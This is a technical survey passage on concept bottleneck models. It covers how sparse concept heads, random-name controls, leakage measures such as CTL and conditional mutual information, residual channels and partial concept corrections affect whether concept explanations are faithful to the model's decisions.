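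Training a model with a limit on the number of concepts is different from training it without one and then showing only its largest weights. Srivastava and colleagues took bird classifiers trained without a limit and kept only the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of predictions for the label-free CBM and 81% for the model from *Language in a Bottle*, so a list of the top five concepts is a poor account of either model.

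### Random names under the same limit

Comparing VLG-CBM with untrained directions is a weak test, because VLG-CBM's concept layer has learned from labels. A stricter control keeps the training and changes only the concept names. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) replaced every concept in VLG-CBM with a meaningless phrase such as "bird pizza" and ran the original procedure on the bird photographs. The model was nearly as accurate as the unrestricted backbone with only one or two concepts per prediction.

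VLG-CBM can be accurate with meaningless concepts because of how it labels images. It assigns each concept to certain classes in advance and looks for the concept only in images of those classes. If "bird pizza" is assigned to one species, every positive label comes from that species, and a score trained on these labels is nearly a detector for the species. Limiting the number of concepts can't reveal this problem, because one such score is enough to predict the species. The strong results for VLG-CBM in the table are therefore no evidence that its scores measure the concepts they are named after.

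When De Santis and colleagues searched for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped for both real and random phrases. After this change, real phrases gave slightly higher accuracy than random ones when the model used few concepts. Limited to about five concepts, this version of VLG-CBM was 69.1% accurate with real phrases, almost the same as the 68.9% for untrained directions on a ResNet-18. This comparison is approximate because the two studies count concepts differently.

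Their count, the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC), uses contributions instead of weights. For each image and class, it is the smallest number of concepts that together supply 95% of the total absolute contribution. In the original forum filter, the quoted insult had contributions of +2.7, +0.4 and −2.0. The two largest supply 92% of the absolute total of 5.1, so the NCC is three. NEC also restricts the whole vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the model. NCC allows more, as long as each decision uses only a few of them.

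De Santis and colleagues also built a CBM from concepts that an SAE found in the backbone, with GPT-4.1 supplying names and labels. It was 73.7% accurate on the birds at an NCC of 5, compared with 76.7% for the backbone. At three to five concepts, models with random names were less accurate than those with real names but still far more accurate than guessing. The difference between real and random names had largely disappeared by ten concepts.

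### What the matrix product leaves open

None of this makes a linear concept layer false by construction. Suppose that z₁ in the two-feature filter measures insults exactly and z₂ measures quotation. Then "3 × insult − 2 × quotation" is a correct account of the decision, even though "0.5 × pizza + 2.5 × Tuesday" gives the same total. In general, any invertible matrix A turns one pair of layers into another with the same output:

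W_F W_c = (W_F A⁻¹)(A W_c)

The output is identical for every choice of A, so we can't tell from accuracy which pair has rows that measure their concepts. To find out, we have to compare the scores with the concepts themselves.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* makes this comparison on artificial images of single objects, whose shape, color and texture determine one of 36 classes. The paper tests two heads on each concept layer. One learns its weights from the layer's scores in the usual way. The other applies the correct rule for mapping true concepts to classes, so it can succeed only if the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

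| Source of the concept examples | Concept accuracy | Learned head | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images like those in the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |

The layer in the top row is linear and measures its concepts perfectly. The layer below it often measures them incorrectly, yet its learned head is just as accurate. For a VLG-CBM with faulty labels from Grounding DINO, the learned head again reached 100%, while the correct rule reached 4%, compared with the 3% expected from guessing.

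This test needs true concept labels and a known rule for the classes, which datasets of real photographs rarely have. Without them, researchers can at least train a control with random concept names, using the same number of concepts, the same labeling procedure and the same limit on the head. Only accuracy above the control's can be evidence for the names.

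## Information leakage into concept scores

A concept score can correctly indicate whether its concept is present on every input and still carry other information that the head uses. Suppose a CBM has to detect whether exactly one of two concepts, A and B, is present (the XOR task from earlier sections). Its head adds the two scores and outputs yes if the total exceeds 1.2.

| True A, B | Scores | Total | Output | Total with true values | Output with true values |
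|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.20 | No | 0 | No |
| 1, 1 | 0.51, 0.51 | 1.02 | No | 2 | Yes (wrong) |
| 1, 0 | 0.99, 0.49 | 1.48 | Yes | 1 | No (wrong) |
| 0, 1 | 0.49, 0.99 | 1.48 | Yes | 1 | No (wrong) |

With a cutoff of 0.5, every concept prediction is correct, and so is every label. No weighted sum of the true values could get every label right, because A and B interact. The head only adds, so the scores must already contain the interaction. When A is present, A's score is 0.99 without B and 0.51 with B. Replacing the scores with the true values makes three of the four outputs wrong.

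The contributions are misleading too. For an input with only A, the answer is yes because B is absent, but the contributions are +0.99 and +0.49, so a reader would conclude that a half-detected B counted towards yes. If a user changes B's score from 0.49 to 0, which agrees with the model's own prediction that B is absent, the total drops to 0.99 and the output changes to no.

### Scores that were never trained on the label

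In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues showed that the scores in CBMs contain more information than the concepts. They suspected that joint training was the cause, because it rewards a score for anything that helps predict the label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, then found leakage in models whose concept predictor had finished training before the labels were used.

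One test used handwritten digits, with "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the concepts and odd or even as the label. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and gave no information about the label. A network that received only the two predicted probabilities should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69%.

The predictor's probabilities still varied from image to image because they depend on how far an image lies from the decision boundary. The scores for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' positions along the direction in which they varied most, and that position alone is enough to predict whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

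Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. The concept loss rewards a score when the concept can be recovered from it, but nothing penalizes the score for containing other information. Training therefore makes the score statistically sufficient for its concept but does not make it minimal. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective.

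Concept scores can also leak information that is useless for the task. Researchers tested this on two sets of artificial images, using a property that affected neither the label nor the concepts, such as the orientation of the scene. The scores of an ordinary CBM still removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about this property in one set and 20.6% in the other. Some leakage therefore occurs because networks don't discard all irrelevant information.

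### Two leakage scores

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, I(a, b), which is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information that a concept's score sᵢ has about the label y, compared with the true concept cᵢ:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(sᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

Dividing by the label's entropy H(y) puts the result between 0 and 1. A negative difference means that the model learned the concept badly, so it counts as zero. Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two scores have about each other:

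ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(sᵢ, sⱼ) / √(H(sᵢ)H(sⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs.

In the XOR example, suppose the four inputs are equally likely, so H(y) is 1 bit. Knowing the true value of A leaves the label at 50:50, so I(c, y) is 0. But A's score is different for each input, and each value goes with only one label: 0.10 and 0.51 with no, 0.49 and 0.99 with yes. The score therefore provides the full 1 bit, and

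CTL = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1

The same holds for B, so the model has the highest possible concepts-task leakage. Its interconcept leakage is also 1, because the true concepts are independent but each score determines the other.

Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with almost the same accuracy. To test how well each model's scores matched the concepts, they gave its head the true concept values and measured how much less accurate it was than a similar head trained on those values.

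| Data | Models compared | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall with true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table | Probabilities / logits as scores | 99.3% / 99.5% | 99.0% / 99.1% | 0 / 30.1 points |
| 2D shapes | λ = 5 / λ = 0.5 | 99.3% / 99.2% | 96.5% / 96.5% | 0 / 13.9 points |
| 3D shapes | λ = 0.1 / λ = 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0 / 67.4 points |

Both models in the last row have perfect accuracy on concepts and labels, but one loses two thirds of its label accuracy when given the correct concept values. CTL and ICL together identified the leakier model in all three pairs.

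Parisini and colleagues trained many CBMs on eight datasets: two versions each of three artificial ones, the bird photographs, and a set of skin lesions. The correlation between CTL and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 for the skin lesions to 0.84 for one version of the 3D shapes, and was statistically significant on every dataset. For ICL, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.86. The models differed mostly in λ, the weight of the concept loss, which affects both leakage and the shortfall. The correlations therefore don't show how well CTL would separate models trained with the same λ, although the first pair in the table had the same λ.

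### Conditions that increase leakage

A small λ lets the model predict the label better even if its concept scores become less accurate. In a simple task where the label was "A or B", scores for A trained with λ = 0.01 followed the label more closely than they followed A. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, raising λ reduced leakage, but only to a minimum above zero. At values of about 10 or more, label accuracy on the artificial table exceeded 90% in only three of five training runs, and leakage on the 3D shapes rose again.

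The minimum was higher when the scores were logits instead of probabilities. A concept is either present or absent, so any further variation in its score can carry other information, and logits allow more of this variation. Suppose the predictor gives a present concept a probability of 0.990 on some inputs and 0.999 on others. The usual concept loss, −ln p, is 0.010 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, so training does little to remove the difference. As logits, the scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a linear head can easily use that gap.

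Concept embedding models (CEMs) leave even more room for leakage, because they represent each concept with a vector of, for example, 16 numbers and pass these vectors to the head. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a CEM for the bird photographs kept essentially the same accuracy with up to 90% of the annotated concepts removed. In their own tests, stronger concept supervision made each vector more informative about its own concept, but also about the other concepts.

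A model is also likely to leak if the concept list omits something the label depends on. Mahinpei and colleagues created data with three independent concepts and a label that was positive when at least two of them were present. They jointly trained a CBM with only two of the concepts and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The true values of those two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but the CBM reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

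Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets and trained models with low, medium and high λ on each. With the reduced lists, a head trained on true concepts was 66% to 84% accurate, down from practically 100%. Leakage increased in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and λ. When λ was low, the CBMs' label accuracy hardly changed, so checking only accuracy would not have revealed that the list was incomplete.

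A linear head has a similar effect when the label depends on interactions between concepts, as in the XOR example. Parisini and colleagues added product terms to three artificial tasks and kept the head linear. Leakage rose in seven of nine cases, and a high λ generally didn't prevent it.

For one of the three tasks, though, either the printed formula or the reported accuracy is probably wrong. The formula defines the positive class as c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ ≥ 2, which holds when c₃ is present together with c₁ or c₂. The weighted sum c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ with a cutoff of 2.5 gives the same answers, so a linear head could solve this task perfectly, but the paper reports an accuracy of 68.7% for a linear head on the true concepts. The other two tasks support the conclusion independently.

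### What different measures can detect

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that all the scores together add about the label once the true concepts are known:

I(y; s | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | s, c)

Conditional mutual information is zero for the XOR example, because the true values of A and B already determine the label and the scores can't add information about it. In the example with a missing concept, the two true concepts leave the label undecided half the time, so the measure could be as high as 0.5 bits. Conditional mutual information therefore detects information from outside the concept list, while CTL also detects an interaction between listed concepts that is encoded in the scores.

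Considering all the scores together can reveal leaked information that is spread thinly across them. CTL can be small in this case because it is an average of values calculated separately for each score. Suppose a CBM has 100 concepts, none of which is related to the label. Each score is mostly independent noise but averages 0.2 standard deviations higher when the label is positive. One such score predicts the label correctly 54% of the time and has a CTL of about 0.007, while the sum of all 100 predicts it correctly 84% of the time.

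The conditional measure is harder to estimate. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores. They estimate leakage as the difference between the two classifiers' average log losses. On artificial data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates nearly always followed the true trend, but their stability depended on the classifier. Boosted trees were the most reliable. Some estimates were negative, although the true value cannot be.

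Two older measures, the impurity scores, test only whether a concept's score contains information about other concepts. The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) uses a small network for every ordered pair of concepts, trained to predict one concept from the other's score. It compares how well these networks predict with how well the true concepts predict each other. The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) tests whether groups of scores reveal a concept outside the group.

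Parisini and colleagues tested OIS and NIS on hard CBMs, whose heads learn from true concepts and receive only yes-or-no concept values. These models should score close to zero, as they did on CTL and ICL. But their OIS was similar to that of leaky models, and it varied so much between evaluations that it often couldn't distinguish between two models. Their NIS was high, and in other tests NIS tended to be lower for the leakier model.

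Almudévar and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.90 between OIS and their own measure of leaked information across five datasets. OIS may therefore be useful for ranking very different kinds of models, even if its absolute values mean little.

Leakage in the scores also doesn't prove that the model depends on the leaked information. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) test this more directly by replacing a model's scores with its own yes-or-no predictions. This changes no concept prediction, so any loss of accuracy must come from removing the finer information in the scores or from giving the head values it rarely receives. In the XOR example, replacing 0.99 and 0.49 with 1 and 0 changes the output.

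The test used pictures of fictional robots, whose type follows from their body parts by a known rule. In a CBM whose concepts were labelled by CLIP, replacing the concept scores with the model's own answers lowered accuracy on the affected robots by 11.3 percentage points, and replacing them with the true values lowered it by 14.7 points. In a CBM whose concepts were chosen by a language model, each replacement lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. These CBMs therefore lost about as much accuracy when the replacement values were correct as when they repeated the model's predictions.

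A CBM trained on accurate labels for a list of visible body parts performed just as well when it was given its own answers, although its CTL was 0.052. Its scores contained extra information, but that information did not affect its decisions.

An energy-based CBM had the opposite problem. Its CTL was only 0.002, but before any intervention it predicts the label from the image and not from its concept scores, so the near-zero leakage does not show whether it uses the concepts. The leakage figures come from a single training run, but both cases follow from how the models are built.

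### Hard scores and independent training

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head. In the XOR example, this would remove all the leakage. A weighted sum of the rounded scores could then classify at most three of the four inputs correctly, so the model would lose the extra accuracy it had gained from leakage.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy by comparing three CBMs with hard scores and three with soft ones. It used the bird photographs and two image collections whose concepts are labelled parts of objects, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. The table gives the range of label accuracies.

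| Images | Hard scores | Soft scores | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

Hard scores didn't reduce accuracy on the birds, whose true attributes are enough to identify the species. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concept values is about 12% accurate. The soft models were at least 71% accurate, so most of their accuracy depended on information that isn't in the concepts. Measuring concept accuracy would not reveal this leakage, because the soft models scored 98–99%.

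Alshami and colleagues found almost no CTL in the hard models and more in the soft ones. They suggest that high concept accuracy limited leakage in the soft models. This is hard to accept given the gap between 12% and 71% and the pairs of equally accurate models from Parisini and colleagues. A low average CTL could instead mean that many scores each leak a little.

Information can still leak through rounded concept scores. A rounded score can be wrong more often for one class than another, and the head can learn from the pattern of errors. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even random yes-or-no concepts captured more about a set of images than one might expect, a result related to the random concept layers in the previous section.

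Independent training also blocks this route, because the head is trained only on true concept values and so doesn't learn to use the extra information. The scores can still contain that information, and it can disturb the output when the head receives soft scores at inference. Accuracy also drops when the true concepts aren't enough for the task.

Making the scores uncorrelated is less effective at preventing leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, which aligns concepts with separate directions in a model's activations and removes the correlations between them. Using three digits as the concepts, they could still predict each one from any of the directions. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, and a whole group of activations can still carry information after whitening that a single summary score doesn't show.

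### A penalty for extra information

Almudévar and colleagues add the missing constraint to the training objective. Their minimal CBM penalizes any information a score contains about the input beyond the value of its own concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this penalty pulls the score towards +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which makes small deviations from these targets less useful to the head.

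The leakage test leaves some known properties out of the concept list. It measures how much uncertainty about an omitted property the scores can remove once the true concepts are known, as a fraction of the property's total uncertainty. The table compares an ordinary CBM with the minimal CBM under the strongest penalty.

| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Label accuracy, ordinary | Label accuracy, minimal |
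|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robot arm | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| 3D shapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty removed all the measured leakage on the two artificial datasets, and accuracy dropped to roughly that of models with hard scores. It removed hardly any on CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for varied images.

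A low value on this measure doesn't rule out leakage of the label itself. Under the weakest penalty, the scores for the 3D shapes removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the omitted properties, but the model still named every object's shape correctly. Its concepts covered the object's colour and size, which alone allow only about 30% accuracy, so the scores must have encoded the shape directly.

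The two studies' results also differ on how the penalty affects concept accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues report a concept accuracy of 95.8% on the birds under the strongest penalty, compared with 96.3% for an ordinary CBM. Alshami and colleagues found that the minimal CBM predicted only 72% of the bird concepts correctly, although its label accuracy of 74% was the highest of the six CBMs they tested. Different settings may explain the discrepancy, but the method needs careful tuning.

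### A leakage loss and a more flexible head

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine two remedies in a model called f-CBM. They add a leakage loss to joint training, based on the same difference in mutual information as CTL:

leakage loss = ([I(sᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))²

Squaring the difference also penalizes a score that has less information about the label than its true concept does. Estimating the probabilities with smooth curves, instead of sorting the scores into bins, makes the loss usable in training. The weight of this loss increases gradually so that the model can learn the concepts first.

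The other change, used in the model from Bénard and colleagues, is a head that applies a learned curve to each concept's score and adds the results, instead of multiplying each score by a fixed weight. This reduces the need for the scores to make up for the limits of a linear head.

Moreau and colleagues tested the two changes separately on news articles with pictures. Replacing the linear head with curves reduced average CTL from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the error in the concept scores, while accuracy stayed at about 98%. Adding the leakage loss reduced CTL from 0.279 to 0.075. It also reduced interconcept leakage, which the loss doesn't target. Accuracy fell from 98.18% to 97.97%.

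In one example, the score for "athletic performance" differed early in training between articles about food, music and technology. The concept should be about equally irrelevant to all three, so the head could use the differences only to tell the classes apart. By the end of training, the three score distributions had almost merged.

The next table compares f-CBM with independent training on short news texts and photographs of 15 bird species. CLIP-base and CLIP-large are smaller and larger versions of the underlying model.

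| Data and model | Accuracy, independent | Accuracy, f-CBM | CTL, independent | CTL, f-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News texts, CLIP-base | 86.6% | 90.6% | 0.028 | 0.005 |
| Birds, CLIP-base | 66.2% | 79.3% | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| Birds, CLIP-large | 72.3% | 85.3% | 0.025 | 0.045 |

The model f-CBM was more accurate in all three cases, but it didn't always leak less. On the birds with CLIP-large, its CTL was almost twice that of independent training, and the error in its concept scores was more than three times as high (0.273 compared with 0.081). It was also about ten points less accurate on the birds than CLIP-large without a concept layer, which was 95.8% accurate.

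Low CTL is weak evidence for f-CBM because f-CBM is trained to minimize nearly the same quantity. Interventions are a more independent test. On the news articles with pictures, f-CBM was the only one of four models that kept improving as researchers replaced more scores with their reference values. The independently trained model improved at first, then levelled off and got slightly worse. The reference values came from similarity scores computed by other models, not from human annotators, so the test shows agreement with those scores but not necessarily with the concepts' names.

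The curves don't remove the cause of leakage in the XOR example. The head still adds one term per concept, so it can't compute XOR from the true values of A and B unless the list includes a concept for their combination. The label loss would still reward scores that contain the interaction, while the leakage loss would penalize them.

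## Residual channels and the effect of correcting a concept

Rounding concept scores and penalizing leakage both cost accuracy when the concept list omits something the label depends on. Many designers therefore give the missing information its own path. A residual channel, or side channel, computes extra numbers z from the input and passes them to the head along with the concept scores. With a linear head, the output becomes

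output = constant + Σ wᵢsᵢ + v·z

The last term has no name, because nothing in training ties z to a property people would recognize. A CBM with such a channel is called a hybrid CBM.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) measured what the residual channel adds when most concepts are missing. They compared a CBM that uses hard concept scores, their own model with 20 residual units, and an ordinary network.

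| Images | Concepts kept | Hard scores only | With residual | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 22 of 112 | 47.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| Animals | 9 of 85 | 68.2% | 91.8% | 92.5% |

With the full concept lists, the residual model was more accurate than the hard CBM by only 2.2 points on the birds and 0.5 points on the animals.

A residual can also make up for a head that is too simple. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) illustrates this with the XOR task, in which the concepts determine the label but a linear head can't compute it from them. A side channel can supply values for "A without B" and "B without A", which the head only has to add. A large residual therefore doesn't prove that the concept list is incomplete.

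### Reporting the residual's share

A simple summary is the residual's share of the absolute contributions, |v·z| / (Σ|wᵢsᵢ| + |v·z|). It is best to subtract each term's dataset average first, because a residual of +2 on every input belongs in the constant term.

The summary also has to keep unnamed terms apart from named ones. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built Steerling-8B, a language model that splits the logit of every output token exactly into three parts: known concepts, "unknown" concepts that the model learned without labels, and a residual. Their concept contribution metric is

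(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

If named concepts contribute 1, unknown concepts 7 and the residual 2, the metric is 80%, although the concepts people have named supply only 10%. For a reader who wants an explanation in words, the unknown concepts belong with the residual.

A small residual can decide which token the model chooses. Suppose token A gets 10.0 from named concepts and 0.3 from the residual, while token B gets 10.1 and −0.2. The residual supplies only about 3% of A's absolute total and 2% of B's, but without it the model would choose B. The residual's share should therefore also be calculated for the difference between the two leading tokens' scores.

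A small share for the residual channel doesn't show that each named term carries only the concept it names, either. Removing the channel reduces its share to zero, but the information it carried may move into the concept scores. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that training on text can make their known concepts encode more than their labels. To limit this, they replace the predicted concepts with the labelled ones in part of the training, less often as training proceeds.

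### Predictions with the channel switched off

Debot and Marra measure reliance on the channel by replacing z with a value that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the prediction stays the same, so at 100% the channel never changes the prediction.

The score needs careful interpretation because two unrelated predictors that each answer yes half the time already agree on 50% of inputs. Debot and Marra's example also understates the sampling error. For a score of 60% on 1,000 inputs, they give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite gives about 56% to 64%.

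They tested several designs on photographs of celebrities and on pairs of handwritten digits, which the models had to add. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even the digit models with a neural network as the head, which could have computed the sum from the digit concepts alone. These models used the channel because nothing in training discouraged it.

Debot and Marra then added a penalty for differences between the outputs with and without the channel. For a linear head on the celebrity photographs, the penalty lowered the best accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%, and much of the weight moved from unnamed units to concepts such as gray hair. On the digit task, however, linear heads were either accurate but completely dependent on the channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate.

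A milder remedy is to switch off the whole channel at random during training, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does. In Debot and Marra's comparison, a version of this method raised the SIS less than their penalty did.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes an early residual channel that adds a separate predictor's output to the weighted sum of concepts. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this addition changed predictions mostly when the concept-based prediction had low confidence and was probably wrong. In such a model, the weighted sum may explain confident decisions well but the rest poorly.

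### The case for benign leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are usually incomplete. A model that uses only the listed concepts will therefore be inaccurate, and few people will want it. The paper counts residual channels as leakage and proposes two conditions under which leakage is benign.

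Let X be the input, Y the label and C the true concepts. The representation of concept i has a part C̄ᵢ that a correction overwrites and a residual part Rᵢ that it leaves unchanged. R is all the residual parts, and Ĉ₋ᵢ is the representations of every concept except i.

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Once the true concepts are known, the residual provides as much information about the label as the whole input does.
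- Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The part that a correction overwrites adds as much information about the label to the rest of the representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

Suppose the forum filter's concept list contains "insult" and "threat" but not "quotation". Its residual is sufficient if it carries everything else that matters for blocking, including whether the message is a quotation. If the residual also encodes whether the message contains an insult, the insult score adds little new information, and localization fails.

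To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga trains with an intervention loss, which is the label loss after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. With the usual cross-entropy loss and a head flexible enough to make the best possible predictions, the lowest achievable loss is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model, so minimizing the loss maximizes the information in the residual. The derivation assumes that corrections overwrite only the concept part, but it doesn't prove localization. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localization because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If the head receives the true concept in a fixed place, using it there is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. In support, the paper reports that when a network was trained with the intervention loss but no concept loss, the units chosen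 for correction still came to predict their concepts, with an average AUC of 0.81.

The main evidence comes from the bird photographs with 22 concepts. A hybrid CBM with 500 unnamed units and the intervention loss was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM, although their concept AUCs were almost equal (0.937 and 0.939). The hybrid's accuracy also rose as researchers corrected more concepts. Marcou and colleagues found that, with 500 residual units, correcting concepts raised their model's accuracy strongly when they used the intervention loss but barely changed it when they did not.

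Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.31 of them with the independent CBM, about as many as two independent CBMs with different random seeds shared (4.45). When trained without the intervention loss, the hybrid shared 2.01. The paper concludes that the hybrid uses concepts much as the independent model does.

That may be true of the named weights, but the comparison is weak evidence of how much the residual contributes. Weights are comparable only on a shared scale, and nothing fixes the scale of the unnamed units. Many small terms can also outweigh a few large ones. For example, 500 contributions of 0.02 add up to 10. The difference in accuracy means the two models disagree on at least a quarter of the images, so the similar weights don't lead to similar decisions.

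### A correction that increases the error

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the two conditions don't guarantee that a correction helps. Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author, so the paper partly refines the original argument.

Their proof uses one named concept C and one omitted property U, both independent and present half the time. The target is Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1. The concept predictor is wrong with probability p. The residual is Z = Ĉ XOR U, which is 1 when exactly one of the predicted concept Ĉ and the omitted property is present. To recover U, the head has to combine the two numbers it receives:

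output = c + b(c XOR z)

With b = 10, suppose both properties are present but the predictor misses the concept.

| | Concept | Residual | Recovered U | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | – | 1 | 11 |
| Before correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| After correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Before the correction, the output is off by 1. The correction fixes the concept but doesn't change the residual, which was computed to match the wrong prediction. The head therefore recovers the wrong value of U, and the output is off by 10. Across all inputs, the mean squared error rises from p to b²p.

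Localization holds exactly here, because both sides of the condition equal 1 bit. The residual falls short of sufficiency by the entropy of the prediction errors, which is 0.08 bits for p = 0.01. Reducing p brings the residual as close to sufficiency as desired, and increasing b then raises the error without limit.

The error after correction can grow without limit, but it stays small relative to the target's variance when the residual is nearly sufficient. With p = 0.01 and b = 10, correction raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to 1, which is about 4% of the target's variance of 25.25. For any b, the error after correction stays below 4p times the variance, and this bound goes to zero as the residual approaches sufficiency. The share of wrong outputs is 1% both before and after the correction. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that nearly sufficient residuals cause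 large relative errors. Espinosa Zarlenga had already said that the conditions alone can't ensure useful corrections, because these also depend on the head.

The head in the proof isn't additive, but corrections can also do harm when the head is linear. Suppose the forum filter has no quotation concept, and its residual has learned to cancel the insult contribution whenever a message is a quotation. For one quoted insult, the predictor gives an insult score of 0.1. The contribution is +0.3, the residual is −0.3, and the total is −2.0, so the filter correctly allows the message. A moderator then corrects the insult score to 1. The contribution rises to +3.0 but the residual stays at −0.3, so the total becomes +0.7 and the filter wrongly blocks the message.

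### Correcting some concepts and correcting all

Verghese and colleagues define intervention harm as the average loss after correcting a set of concepts minus the average loss before any correction. Endpoint harm is the harm after correcting every concept, and partial harm is the harm after correcting only some. Partial harm matters more in practice, because few users will check 50 concepts for one image.

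Correcting only some of the concepts can make a decision worse even without a residual. If the original filter, with weights of +3.0 for insult and −2.5 for quotation, misses both concepts in a quoted insult, the total is −2.0 and the message passes. Correcting only the insult score raises the total to +1.0 and blocks the message. Correcting the quotation score as well lowers the total to −1.5, and the message passes again.

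The intervention loss covers only the endpoint. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which samples a set of already corrected concepts, corrects one more, and penalizes any increase in the label loss:

monotonic loss = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

They don't let this penalty change the concept predictions, so it can act only on the residual and the head.

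They first tested both losses on artificial data with five named concepts and a linear head. Without either loss, 84% of the possible orders of correction passed through a harmful state. The intervention loss made endpoint harm negative, meaning full correction helped, but partial harm remained. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the maximum partial harm by up to 99.7%.

For the bird photographs, they chose 80 different sets of 50 concepts and trained three hybrid CBMs with linear heads and 32 residual units on each set. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders.

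- The intervention loss changed average endpoint harm from +0.0198 to −0.0019. However, 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state, and the maximum partial harm averaged 0.0054.
- Adding the monotonic loss reduced these figures to 51.4% and 0.0004.

Label accuracy was about 78% in all three cases. The extra losses made the concept predictions slightly worse, raising the mean squared error from 0.141 to 0.156 with the intervention loss and to 0.146 with both losses. Harm was greater for concept sets that left more of the label unexplained.

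The percentages make the problem look larger than it was, because an order counts as harmful if the loss rises by more than a hundred-millionth at any point. A rise of 0.0054 lowers the probability of the correct species by only about 0.5% in a typical case. But the losses are averages over the whole test set, so a correction that is harmless on average may still make the prediction for a single image much worse.

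### What a contribution predicts

People often read a contribution as a prediction: if this concept were absent, the output would be lower by this amount. With a linear head, this holds for a change to the score alone, but not necessarily for a change to the input. If a user rewrote the quoted insult without the insult, the filter would compute a new residual as well, and the total would change by

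wᵢΔsᵢ + v·Δz + the changes in the other named contributions

The weight predicts the effect of a different message only if the last two parts are close to zero. Researchers can check this by comparing the model's outputs on pairs of inputs that differ in a single concept.

Marcou and colleagues bring the two kinds of change closer together by letting a correction update the residual. Their model learns how concepts and residual units vary together for each input. With one concept and one unit, a change of Δs in the concept's logit shifts the expected logit of the unit by

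Δz = [Cov(s, z) / Var(s)] × Δs

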